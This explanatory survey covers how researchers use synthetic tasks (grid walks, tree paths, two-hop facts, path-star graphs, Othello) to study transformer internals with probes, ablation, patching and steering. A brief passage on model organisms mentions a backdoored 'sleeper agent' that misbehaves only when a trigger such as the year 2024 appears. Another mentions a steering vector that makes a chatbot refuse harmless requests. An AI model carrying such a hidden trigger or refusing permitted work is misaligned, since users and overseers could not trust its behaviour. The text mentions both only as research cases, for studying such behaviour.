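# Synthetic structured tasks as testbeds for understanding model internals, and their limits

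## The tasks, the models and the tools

A structured task is an artificial task generated by explicit rules, so researchers know both the correct answer and the hidden state behind every input, such as the layout of a map or the position of the pieces on a board. Researchers give these tasks to transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to study their internals. A few lines of code can produce the hidden state, and anyone can check a claim about the model's internals against it, whereas nobody can write down the full state that a model ought to be tracking in ordinary text. Because the task is artificial, however, a finding may apply to little else.

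Take nine words on a grid:

```
apple   bird   sand
house   milk   sun
car     egg    plane
```

A random walk starts on one word and moves at each step to a horizontal or vertical neighbour. The model receives the words of the walk, never the grid, and has to continue it. Suppose the walk so far is:

> apple bird milk house apple

The next word can be *bird* or *house*. A model could find the earlier *apple* and repeat the word that followed it, which gives *bird*. It could also build an internal record of which words are neighbours. A model that answers *bird* might be using either method, but with the second, *house* is an equally good answer. Although the prompt never shows *house* after *apple*, it does show a step from *house* to *apple*, and steps on this grid go both ways.

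*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task as in-context graph tracing. A model's score is the total probability it puts on valid neighbours, so 0.5 on *bird* and 0.3 on *house* would give 0.8. The paper's walks are much longer than five words, up to 1,400 on a grid of sixteen.

### The task families

Walks on a grid are one family among several. The table gives a sample of each.

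| Family | Sample input | Hidden state | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph edges | car egg, sun rock, egg sun, rock car, egg … | a ring of four words | car or sun |
| Walks on a grid | apple bird milk house apple … | the grid | bird or house |
| Relation queries | Ann is the parent of Ben. Ben is the parent of Cal. Who is Cal's grandparent? | a family tree | Ann |
| Board games | f5 d6 c3 d3 c4 … (moves in Othello) | the discs on the board | any legal move, such as f4 |
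| Modular arithmetic | 8 + 9 = … (on a 12-hour clock) | the sum, wrapped round at 12 | 5 |

The families differ in how well a model can do with a shortcut such as copying. Copying works well on a plain walk but fails on the relation query above, where the answer combines two facts given separately in the prompt. Researchers can also change a task to make copying less useful. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), the walk runs over sixteen hidden places, each of which emits one of four words at random, and the test includes steps between words that the model has never seen side by side.

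### Three set-ups

The same walk can go into three quite different experiments, and people often confuse them.

In one kind of experiment, researchers train a small transformer from scratch on a single structured task, so it learns everything it computes from examples of the rules. In another, a language model pretrained on ordinary text is given the task in its prompt. A prompt does not change a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the model has to handle the task with mechanisms it learned for other purposes. Park and colleagues worked this way, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights. The claim "transformers build maps of graphs" could therefore describe a small network after long training on one graph, or a large one that has just processed a 1,400-word prompt.

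The remaining set-up tests the methods themselves. Researchers deliberately put something into a model and then check whether their tools can find it. They can write the weights by hand, so that they know the mechanism exactly, or they can fine-tune a language model to show some unwanted or odd behaviour, which makes it a model organism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses one such "sleeper agent", which misbehaves only when a trigger such as the year 2024 is present. After this kind of fine-tuning, researchers know what the model does but still have to find out how it does it.

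Ziming Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), sorts experiments by whether the data is simple or complex and, separately, whether the network is. A small model trained on modular addition is simple in both. Graph tracing in Llama pairs simple data with a complex network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does the reverse, analyzing transformers that have at most two layers but predict ordinary text. Mainstream AI is complex in both, and Liu calls everything else a toy model. The scheme doesn't separate prompt data from training data. In graph tracing, only the prompt is simple, while Llama's training data was highly complex. The scheme also has no place for models with a planted mechanism, which may be tiny or large.

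Liu also states the standard objection to toy models, that a result may fail in a real model or hold there for entirely different reasons. His answer is to interpolate between the toy and the real case by changing one feature at a time. In one project, his students studied a phenomenon in an image generator that also appeared in a tiny network trained on two-dimensional data, but nobody could tell whether the mechanism was the same. Liu suggested keeping the full-sized network and cutting the photo collection to ten images, one per class.

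### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the grid tasks each word is one token. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector at each position, computes something, and adds the result back in:

*stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output*

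This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel that does no computing itself. Whatever one layer writes to the stream stays there for later layers to read, unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, and only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys computed at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets, and the head copies a mixture of the positions' contents in proportion to these weights. Where a head attends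 is therefore separable from what it copies.

### An induction circuit, step by step

The induction circuit is the best-understood mechanism built from these parts. It applies the rule "if B followed A before, predict B after A" and needs two heads in different layers. It works as follows on the walk *apple bird milk house apple*.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each word one position forward. Position 2 now holds "*bird*, preceded by *apple*", position 3 holds "*milk*, preceded by *bird*", and so on.
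2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current word, *apple*. Its keys come from the "preceded by" information and not from the words themselves. The only match is at position 2.
3. The head therefore puts most of its weight on position 2, and copies the word that stands there, *bird*.
4. The copied vector goes into the residual stream at position 5 and raises the probability of *bird* as the next word.

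A single layer cannot do this, because the key at position 2 must contain information about position 1 before the induction head reads it. Elhage and colleagues found such circuits in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. The rule does not depend on which words A and B are, and the heads in their study also continued repeated sequences of random tokens.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by what they do on a repeated random sequence, which gives a way to find them in models too large to analyze by hand. The ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* turns this definition into a score. It gives Llama a sequence of 32 random tokens twice in a row and measures, for each token in the second half, how much attention a head gives to the position just after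 that token's first appearance. It then ranks all 1,024 heads by this score.

In the example, the circuit gives no support to *house*. A model that only copies should therefore behave differently on a short walk from one that has worked out the neighbours. The difference fades on a long walk, because every word eventually follows each of its neighbours and copying then yields all the valid answers. Researchers still dispute how much of graph tracing in language models this circuit explains.

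### What the tools can show

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable, such as the row of the current word, from a model's activations (the vectors inside it during a run). If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the variable is decodable. This is evidence that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it, and the probe may have computed the variable itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a control task, which checks whether a probe is reading the model or merely learning the task. Researchers can also work out the floor, the score that a probe could reach from simple features of the input. If a probe on the raw input finds the row just as well, a high score on the activations means little.

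Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. Researchers usually plot the first two. Park and colleagues average the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and plot one point per word; after enough context, the points form a recognisable grid. Such a plot can suggest a hypothesis, but the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that matter to the output. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the first two components still showed the days in their usual order, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring.

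To learn what a model's output depends on, researchers have to intervene. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average value and measures how much performance drops. If a model's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2 without a certain head, three quarters of the performance depended on that head, at least on those inputs. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that the size of the drop varies with the replacement value and the metric. A crude replacement can break a model just by giving later layers an input unlike those seen in training. A fair test also removes random components of the same size for comparison.

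Patching replaces an activation in one run with the same activation from another run. For example, we can run the model on *apple bird milk house apple* and on *apple rock milk house apple*. We then repeat the first run, but at a layer between the two heads we replace the residual stream at position 2 with the one from the second run. If the prediction changes from *bird* to *rock*, the inserted vector contained enough information to produce the new answer.

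Patching and ablation can give different results and both be correct. Suppose two heads both copy *bird*, and either one alone would suffice. Removing one changes nothing because the other still copies the word, but patching either one may be enough to flip the answer. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that a component can be sufficient to flip a decision even though no single removal flips it. Patching can also mislead, since the inserted vector can activate a pathway that was dormant in the normal run.

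Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation, often the difference between the average activations for two kinds of prompt. Adding a "refusal" vector can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, which shows that the vector influences behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that this does not show how the behaviour normally arises, because the vector may shift several things at once. They also warn that a vector found on one set of prompts may not work on another.

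In practice, the information that probes can decode from a model can differ from the information that affects its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count accurately from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer where probes could decode little.

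### When an internal state counts as a world model

Many of these experiments test whether a model contains a world model, a term that authors use in different ways. Here it means an internal state that tracks the process behind the data and that the model's predictions depend on. Accurate predictions alone do not show that a model has such a state. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that plays back tic-tac-toe positions from a lookup table. The program is always right, but it would be odd to say that it has a model of the game.

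The minimum requirement is that the state can be decoded from the model's internals. To rule out trivial cases, Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can recover the state from the raw input or from the output. Modular addition fails the output condition if the state is the sum, since the sum is the answer. In Othello the output is a move, so finding a full board inside the model would be more of a discovery.

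The state should also be editable, so that changing it changes the output according to the rules. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on product reviews in which one neuron tracked the sentiment of the text. Fixing the neuron at one value produced positive continuations, and fixing it at another produced negative ones.

A model uses a state if its prediction in an unmodified run depends on that state. A successful edit is not enough to show this, because the edit may have worked through a dormant pathway. Evidence of use comes from removing the state and finding that the predictions get worse in the way the rules imply.

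The strictest requirement is that the model can use the state for a new task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" if it is decodable but plays no causal role in the response, and "flexibly deployable" if it can also be used in contexts other than the one that produced it. They show a model a walk and then a few word pairs that follow a rule such as "two steps down". On the grid above, *apple* goes with *car* and *bird* with *egg*, so *sand* should go with *plane*. One step down would be too easy, because those pairs occur side by side in the walk and a model could guess among them. Two-step pairs can also appear close together in the walk, so *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) drops every question whose answer stood exactly two places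 from the query word.

These tests are not strictly ordered, since the counting experiment shows that a state can affect the output where a simple probe hardly finds it. Still, most disagreements about world models are easier to follow once each side says which test its evidence passed.

A finding carries over from one setting to another when the same kind of test shows the same mechanism in the new one. Similar behaviour or a similar picture is not enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful intervention supports a claim about the conditions tested, and that going further takes additional assumptions or evidence. Work on induction heads shows how hard this standard is to meet. Olsson and colleagues found heads with the right copying behaviour in models of many sizes. For the stronger claim that these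 heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, they rated their evidence as strong and causal in small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational in large ones.

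## Relation queries and graph edges learned by training

A model must combine two facts to identify someone's grandparent, and may have to combine five or more to find a route through a tree. Several groups have trained small transformers on such tasks and then examined their internals. In some experiments, the facts appear in the prompt and change with every example. In others, they stay fixed throughout training, so the model can store them in its weights. This difference can determine whether a model learns the task at all. Ordinary training fails on a star-shaped graph of nine nodes when the graph is in the prompt, but succeeds on one of 50,000 nodes when the edges are in the weights.

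### Climbing a tree, one edge per layer

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges in random order and then names a goal and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. Here is a smaller case:

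> 9→8, 3→5, 7→2, 3→7, 9→4, 7→9. Goal: 8. Root: 3.

The answer is *7 9 8*. On the way down from 3, every node offers a choice of two children. On the way up from 8 there is no choice, because each node has only one parent. The trained model works backwards from the goal:

1. In layer 1, attention copies the source of each edge to the position of its target, so the position of 8 now holds "8, reached from 9". The same layer copies the goal to the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
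2. In layer 2, the head at the last position looks for the edge that ends in 8 and copies its source, 9.
3. Layer 3 does the same with 9 and finds 7, and layer 4 then finds 3.
4. The last position now holds the whole chain from 8 up to 3. Since the path has only reached 3 so far, the next node is 7.

Brinkmann and colleagues call these "deduction heads". They work like induction heads, except that they copy the token before the match. Layer 1 is used for preparation, so a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges, or five for this six-layer model.

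The model solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. A probe reading complete edges from the target positions had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a more demanding test called causal scrubbing, a form of patching that checks what an activation represents. If the head in layer 3 writes only the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that place. They made such swaps throughout the model, and it kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges.

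The model has too few layers to trace longer paths in a single climb, so it uses two additional methods. First, it starts extra climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores these partial paths at positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them where they overlap. Patching those positions made no difference when the goal was up to four edges away, hardly any at five, and a large difference beyond that. The last two layers also raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own. This is an informed guess, since a long path can't continue through a node without children.

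A transformer can also get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, which takes more tokens but no more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task and shows that a one-layer transformer can learn it by writing the path from goal to root and then reversing that path.

Brinkmann and colleagues did not test a pretrained language model, and they say it is unclear whether one would use similar mechanisms. Their set-up also makes the task easier than it would be with ordinary text. Each node has one token as a source and another as a target, and the analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root.

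### Two-hop facts stored in the weights

A fact has the form (e1, r1) → e2, for example (Ann, mother) → Beth. With a second fact, (Beth, birthplace) → Oslo, the answer to the two-hop query (Ann, mother, birthplace) is Oslo. Beth is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the query nor the answer.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts of this kind. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of them also formed part of two-hop training queries. Call these the practised facts. Training went through three stages:

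1. The model memorized its training data and failed on nearly all new two-hop queries.
2. It began to answer new combinations of practised facts. Such delayed generalization is known as grokking and also occurs in modular addition.
3. Much later, it could answer queries whose first hop was an unpractised fact, provided the second hop was a practised one.

The model never correctly answered queries with a second hop it had not practised. To find out why, Ye and colleagues kept certain facts out of the second position in training but left them in other roles. In the example, the model could know that Beth's birthplace is Oslo, and correctly use this to name the country of Beth's birthplace, yet still fail to give the birthplace of Ann's mother. Performance on other queries did not change. The model can use a fact as a second hop only if that fact appeared as a second hop in training, a condition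 Ye and colleagues call a query-level match.

The two hops differ because a transformer processes text from left to right. Its vector at "mother" depends only on "Ann mother", so it is identical in the single fact and in the two-hop query. Training on single facts therefore shapes the same vector that the two-hop query uses for its first hop. The second hop doesn't benefit in this way, because its input is the word "Beth" in the single fact but an internal vector that stands for Beth in the two-hop query.

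This study also has a clear case of a variable that is decodable but not used. In the memorization stage, Ye and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the layer 5 activations at "mother" (a technique called the logit lens). This gave the right bridge entity in 92% of cases for practised facts, when the model could still answer almost no new queries. They then patched the vector from this position into an unrelated query, such as (Dan, boss, employer). If the answer changes to Beth's employer, the vector works as "Beth" in the new context. These swaps almost always failed in the memorization stage and succeeded later, mainly in the middle layers.

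Between the stages, the vectors for the same bridge entity in different queries went from scattered to tightly clustered. Ye and colleagues consider this clustering necessary but not sufficient for generalization, because in larger models the clusters formed well before accuracy rose. The evidence linking clustering to generalization is mostly correlational. They trained all of their models from scratch and offer the results only as "preliminary guidance" on pretrained language models.

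The query-level match does not hold for transformers in general. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models only on single facts, so every two-hop query was new. The models failed on these queries, as expected. The researchers then added training examples called identity bridges, in which the bridge entity is both input and output (Beth → Beth). With these examples, models of three modern designs answered nearly all two-hop queries when there was only one possible first relation, but accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose to nine.

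Their explanation is that ordinary training never tells the model that Beth as an answer and Beth as a question are the same thing. But the model doesn't use the bridge to reason in two steps. Lin and colleagues analyzed a simplified one-layer model in which each input token gives a fixed score to every possible output, and the scores simply add up:

*scores = row(Ann) + row(mother) + row(birthplace)*

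The relation rows only select a type of answer; "birthplace", for instance, favours all cities equally. Ann's own row must therefore favour Oslo, although no training example links the two. Beth's row has to favour both Oslo, because of the fact about her birthplace, and Beth, because of the identity example. Ann's row has to favour Beth. Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards solutions with few independent patterns, so it reuses Beth's pattern for Ann, which makes Ann's row favour Oslo too. Without the identity example, Beth's row does not favour Beth, and nothing connects it to Ann's. For one relation per hop, Lin and colleagues prove that the model answers every two-hop query correctly with identity examples and none correctly without them.

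This is a shortcut from subject to answer. It doesn't encode which first relation the query named, which fits the decline in accuracy as the number of relations grows. A standard GPT-2 model's accuracy declined in step with the simplified model's, so it probably relies on the same shortcut. Stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or smaller initial weights recovered much of the accuracy. They also brought the vector for "Ann mother" closer to the one for "Beth", as a real two-step computation would require.

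To check this on real facts, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models on single facts from a public dataset, TwoHopFact. They then prompted the models without the first relation, asking in which city a novel "was born" without mentioning its author. When a model had learned to answer the full two-hop question, fine-tuning had also raised the probability of the author's birthplace on this prompt. When it still answered wrongly, the probability had risen only slightly. A shortcut would explain this pattern, but a model that computes the author internally might also fill in the missing relation and produce the same rise. The study measured only output probabilities, and distinguishing the two explanations would require intervening on the activations.

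### Two-hop chains in the prompt

In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) put the facts in the prompt. Each prompt interleaves the links of five chains of the form A→B, B→C, and ends with the A of one chain. The model has to give that chain's C. All the names change from prompt to prompt, so memorizing them doesn't help. The model has three layers with one attention head each.

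Over roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned to pick one of the five end names at random. Soon after step 800, its accuracy jumped to 100%. Guo and colleagues worked out the mechanisms behind both behaviors.

Even guessing takes some computation, because the model has to distinguish end names from bridge names. A bridge name occurs once as the target of an arrow and once as the source of another, while an end name occurs only as a target. Roughly, the model adds to a name's score when it is a target and subtracts from it when it is a source. The two contributions cancel for each bridge name, and the five end names are left with about equal scores.

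After the jump, the model follows the right chain. Layer 1 copies each source to its target. In layer 2, the head at the final position finds the bridge, which is the name whose source matches the query. Layer 3 repeats the search with the bridge and finds the end. As in the tree model, one layer prepares the edges and each later layer follows one, though here in the forward direction, so a chain of k hops takes k + 1 layers.

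To explain why the change is so abrupt, Guo and colleagues reduced this mechanism to three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ, one for each layer:

```
w1 = S(α, N)
w2 = S(β · w1, 2N)
w3 = S(γ · w1 · w2, 2N)        where S(u, M) = e^u / (e^u + M)
```

Here S is the share of attention that the right item receives when competing with M others, and N reflects the length of the prompt. The strength of each layer depends on the layers before it. Raising γ has little effect while w1 and w2 are close to zero, but once they grow, all three numbers rise together. In simulated training, the loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then dropped suddenly. There was no guessing phase because the equations don't model guessing. The simulation shows that forming this mechanism is enough to cause a sudden drop in loss, but because the mechanism is built in, the simulation cannot rule out that a different mechanism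 would also cause one.

Guo and colleagues also tested pretrained models from 2023 and 2024, mainly Llama-2-7B, on the same task in plain English. The prompts stated, for example, that an invented species belongs to a genus and that the genus belongs to a family. A single distracting chain halved the probability of the correct answer, and the wrong family became about as likely as the right one. After they fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, it answered correctly with up to four distracting chains, as their account of the small model had predicted.

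Guo and colleagues conclude that the language model, Llama, starts out with the guessing mechanism and switches to the sequential one. Their evidence is behavioural, because they chose not to look for the responsible heads in Llama, where they expected too many to make sense of. The behaviour carries over to the larger model, but any mechanism that ignores irrelevant chains would pass the same test, so it is unknown whether the mechanism carries over too.

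### The path-star graph

A path-star graph consists of d arms that meet at a central node. Each arm is l nodes long, counting the centre. With d = 3 and l = 4, it might look like this:

```
      2 — 9 — 4
     /
    7 — 5 — 1 — 8
     \
      3 — 6 — 0
```

The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, followed by the start, 7, and a goal, say 8. The model should answer *7 5 1 8*. The only real decision is which arm to enter, and a model that picks at random gets the whole path right with probability 1/d, or one in three. The simple solution is to follow the edges back from 8 and reverse the result.

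Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, designed this task to show that standard training can fail on an easy problem. The culprit, they argue, is teacher-forcing, which means that while the model learns to predict each token of the answer, it sees all the correct tokens before it. Failure then takes two steps:

1. To predict 1, the model sees *7 5* and can look up the only edge that leads outward from 5. The same trick gives 8 after 1. An induction head can do this, so the model learns it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.
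2. Only the 5 is left to teach the model to plan. To get it right, the model has to chain several backward lookups, and a chain with one wrong link does no better than chance. If there are C candidate operations for each of k links, training has to find one combination among C^k, with no signal that it is getting warmer.

The results fit this account. A small transformer, Mamba (a different type of network) and the pretrained language model GPT-2 large all learned their training examples perfectly but scored about 1/d on new graphs of the same shape. When Bachmann and Nagarajan forced the first step onto a random arm, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even though it led to the wrong goal. This tests the cheat directly, but only through inputs and outputs, without examining the heads. For GPT-2 large, the test concerns what the model learned in fine-tuning, not what it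 had learned from ordinary text.

Brinkmann's trees do not cause the same failure. A node on the path often has two children, so looking up an edge from the previous node does not determine the next node. The paths also vary in length, so the model practises many short climbs, which probably lead it to longer ones.

Work by Arvid Frydenlund supports this reading. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) showed that a transformer can represent a solution, so the difficulty lies in learning it. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund confirmed the failure on graphs of just nine nodes and found several small changes that remove it while keeping next-token training. One is to hide or replace some of the earlier answer tokens during training. If the 5 is hidden, the model can predict 1 only by stepping back once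 from the goal, which is part of the procedure it needs for predicting 5. Training on the later tokens then helps the model learn pieces of the task instead of only the cheat.

The order of the edges also matters. Because the model can't attend to later tokens, it must learn separate rules for edges that come before and after the ones they connect to when the order is random. When the edges of each arm were listed in order, the model learned the task without any other help.

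Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that next-token training would cause similar trouble in richer planning tasks, such as writing a story whose opening depends on a backstory revealed later. Frydenlund considers this unfounded, or at least very limited, because it takes so little to make the task learnable. But the fixes work less well as the arms get longer and more numerous, and the experiments test no more than five arms. Frydenlund deliberately avoided pretrained models and inferred what the small models compute from which training variants succeed, without examining their internals.

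### Edges in the weights: a lookup table or a map

In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used one very large path-star graph throughout training instead of putting the graph in the prompt. The model memorized individual edges in both directions and also saw full paths for 75% of the arms. In the test, it received the outer end of one of the remaining arms and had to write the path to it from the centre. With 10,000 arms, the model reached up to 100% accuracy, where chance is one in 10,000.

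The model succeeded even when trained only on the first step of each path, which cannot be learned when the graph is in the prompt. This means that the step itself had become easy, not that the model had avoided the Clever Hans cheat. The step seems to be easier because of how the model stores the edges.

The usual assumption is that a network stores such facts as a lookup table, or associative memory. Every node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), unrelated to the others, and a separate weight matrix W records which pairs are connected:

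*score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)*

The score is high only if u and v share an edge. In the small graph above, 8 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 5, but no edge connects 8 and 5. Finding the right arm takes one lookup per edge, and this kind of chain is hard to learn through training.

In a geometric memory, the information is in the node vectors themselves:

*score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)*

Nodes that are near each other in the graph get similar vectors, even if they never occurred together in training. Suppose node 8 has the vector (1.0, 0.1), node 5 has (0.9, 0.2), and node 2 has (0.1, 1.0). The score of 8 with 5 is then 0.92, and its score with 2 is 0.20. To choose an arm, the model picks the neighbour of the centre that scores highest with the goal. This takes one step, however long the arm is.

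Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this layout in their trained models, where the vector for the end of an arm was closer to that for the first node of its own arm than to those for the first nodes of other arms. When they froze the node vectors at random values, which leaves only the lookup table, models failed at the path task. This is evidence that the models use the layout to solve the task. The layout develops in the weights during training, unlike the maps that Park and colleagues found, which form while a model processes its prompt.

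It is harder to say why the model ends up with a map, since a lookup table would fit the edges equally well. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested four obvious explanations and rejected them all:

- **The path examples require it.** The layout also appears when the model trains only on single edges.
- **A lookup table does not fit into the network.** With frozen node vectors, the same small networks still memorize every edge. The layout also appears without weight decay or dropout, two common methods of discouraging memorization.
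- **A lookup table is harder to find.** In small tests with wide networks, gradient descent found one in two steps, while the geometric layout took about 100.
- **A map is more compact.** For a path-star graph the two take up about the same space, within a factor of two, because the graph has about as many edges as nodes.

A partial answer comes from a simpler network that consists only of node vectors. Training this network on single edges gradually filters out all but the few patterns that change most slowly from one node to the next along the graph. These patterns (the top eigenvectors of the graph's negative Laplacian matrix) capture the graph's overall shape. But this network cannot store an ordinary lookup table, so it cannot show why a transformer, which can store both, ends up with the map.

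The same analysis may explain the identity bridge. Without examples that link a node to itself, a network can learn a zigzag layout in which direct neighbours lie far apart. Adding such examples usually removes the zigzag, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest is why identity statements help with two-hop queries.

These results all come from models trained from scratch on artificial graphs. Noroozizadeh and colleagues did not test a pretrained language model, and they doubt that moving to natural language would be simple, because names there span several tokens and relations are worded in many ways. They also see no clear way yet to separate the two kinds of storage in a network with many layers, which a test on a pretrained model would require.

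## Reading and editing the board in models trained on Othello

Unlike the graph in a navigation task, the board in Othello changes with every move, and a model trained on lists of moves never receives the board itself. Since 2022, researchers have re-examined the same kind of small Othello model with simpler probes, stricter controls and altered rules. Their results test the early claim that such a model learns a world model.

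### The flipping rule

Black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

Here is the board after F5 D6 C3 D3 C4. Black (x) moved first, and white (o) moves next.

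```
    A B C D E F G H
 2  . . . . . . . .
 3  . . x o . . . .
 4  . . x x x . . .
 5  . . . o x x . .
 6  . . . o . . . .
```

The disc on D4 began white, then turned black on move 3, white on move 4 and black again on move 5, although D4 never occurs in the list of moves. Whether a disc flips depends on the colours left by earlier flips, so working out a disc's colour from even a short list of moves can take many steps. Telling whether a square is empty is much easier, because it stays empty until someone plays there.

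The colours also determine white's legal moves, which are B3, B5, F3, F4, G5 and G6. F4 is legal only because it traps the black disc on E5 against the white one on D6.

### A board inside a move predictor

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each playable square was one token, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies next to C5. The trained model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained model. Memorizing games cannot explain the low error rate. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

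They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong in the model's seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network. The trained network's activations therefore contain much more information about the board than the untrained network's, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a nonlinear probe may itself have computed the board.

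To find out whether the predictions depend on this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They repeatedly adjusted the activation vector x in whatever direction made the probe report the desired board:

*x ← x − α · (gradient of the probe's error on the edited board)*

They made this edit at the position of the latest move, starting at a chosen layer and repeating it in each later layer, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board from earlier positions.

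Suppose the edit turns E5 white in the example. F4 becomes illegal because it no longer traps anything. E3 becomes legal because it traps E4 against E5, and B2 becomes legal because it traps C3 and D4. If the edit works, the model should stop predicting F4 and start predicting E3 and B2, without changing its other predictions.

The test covers 1,000 such cases. For each, it compares the model's top N moves with the N legal moves on the edited board and counts the moves wrongly included or left out. Editing reduces the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.12. Edits also work for boards that no legal game could produce, so the model is not just recalling familiar positions. These results partly answer the worry that the nonlinear probe works out the board from unrelated information, because changing that information would be unlikely to produce the right new moves.

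### Mine and yours

The linear probes had failed because their labels were black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% using the black and white labels.

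A little arithmetic shows why the labels matter. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let the turn be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then a disc's colour, with +1 for black, is a product:

*colour = ownership × turn*

A linear probe can add ownership and turn but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover a disc's colour even if the activations contain both ownership and turn. A probe with one hidden layer can do the multiplication. The original nonlinear probe therefore probably computed only the last step, converting ownership and turn into colour.

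The relative labels also make editing much simpler. Since white moves next in the example, turning E5 white means changing it from "yours" to "mine". This takes one vector addition at each layer:

*x ← x + α · (the "E5 is mine" direction)*

Nanda and colleagues reduced the average number of errors to 0.10 with this method, about the same as with the gradient method. Erasing a disc by adding an "empty" direction gave an average of 0.02 errors.

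Researchers can also use linear directions to trace where the model's information about the board comes from. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares have been played to later positions in the move sequence, and a probe placed immediately afterwards can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's past moves, and others only to the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for discs that have just flipped. Subtracting this direction for one such disc brought the model's predictions closer to those for the unflipped board, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. This finding alone does not explain how the model combines so many flips, since eight layers are too few to replay up to 60 moves one after another.

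*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) refines earlier probes by treating squares and colours as distinct concepts. A separate probe for each square ignores what "E5 is mine" and "E6 is mine" have in common.

### What a probe could get from the moves alone

A score of 80% on board squares is less impressive than it sounds. In the example, anyone who ignores flipping altogether still gets 61 of the 64 squares right, including all 55 empty squares and six of the nine discs. Only D4, D5 and E5 are wrong.

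Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging every probe score against both its floor and a ceiling, the best possible score from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the result is the share of it that the probe recovers:

*share = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)*

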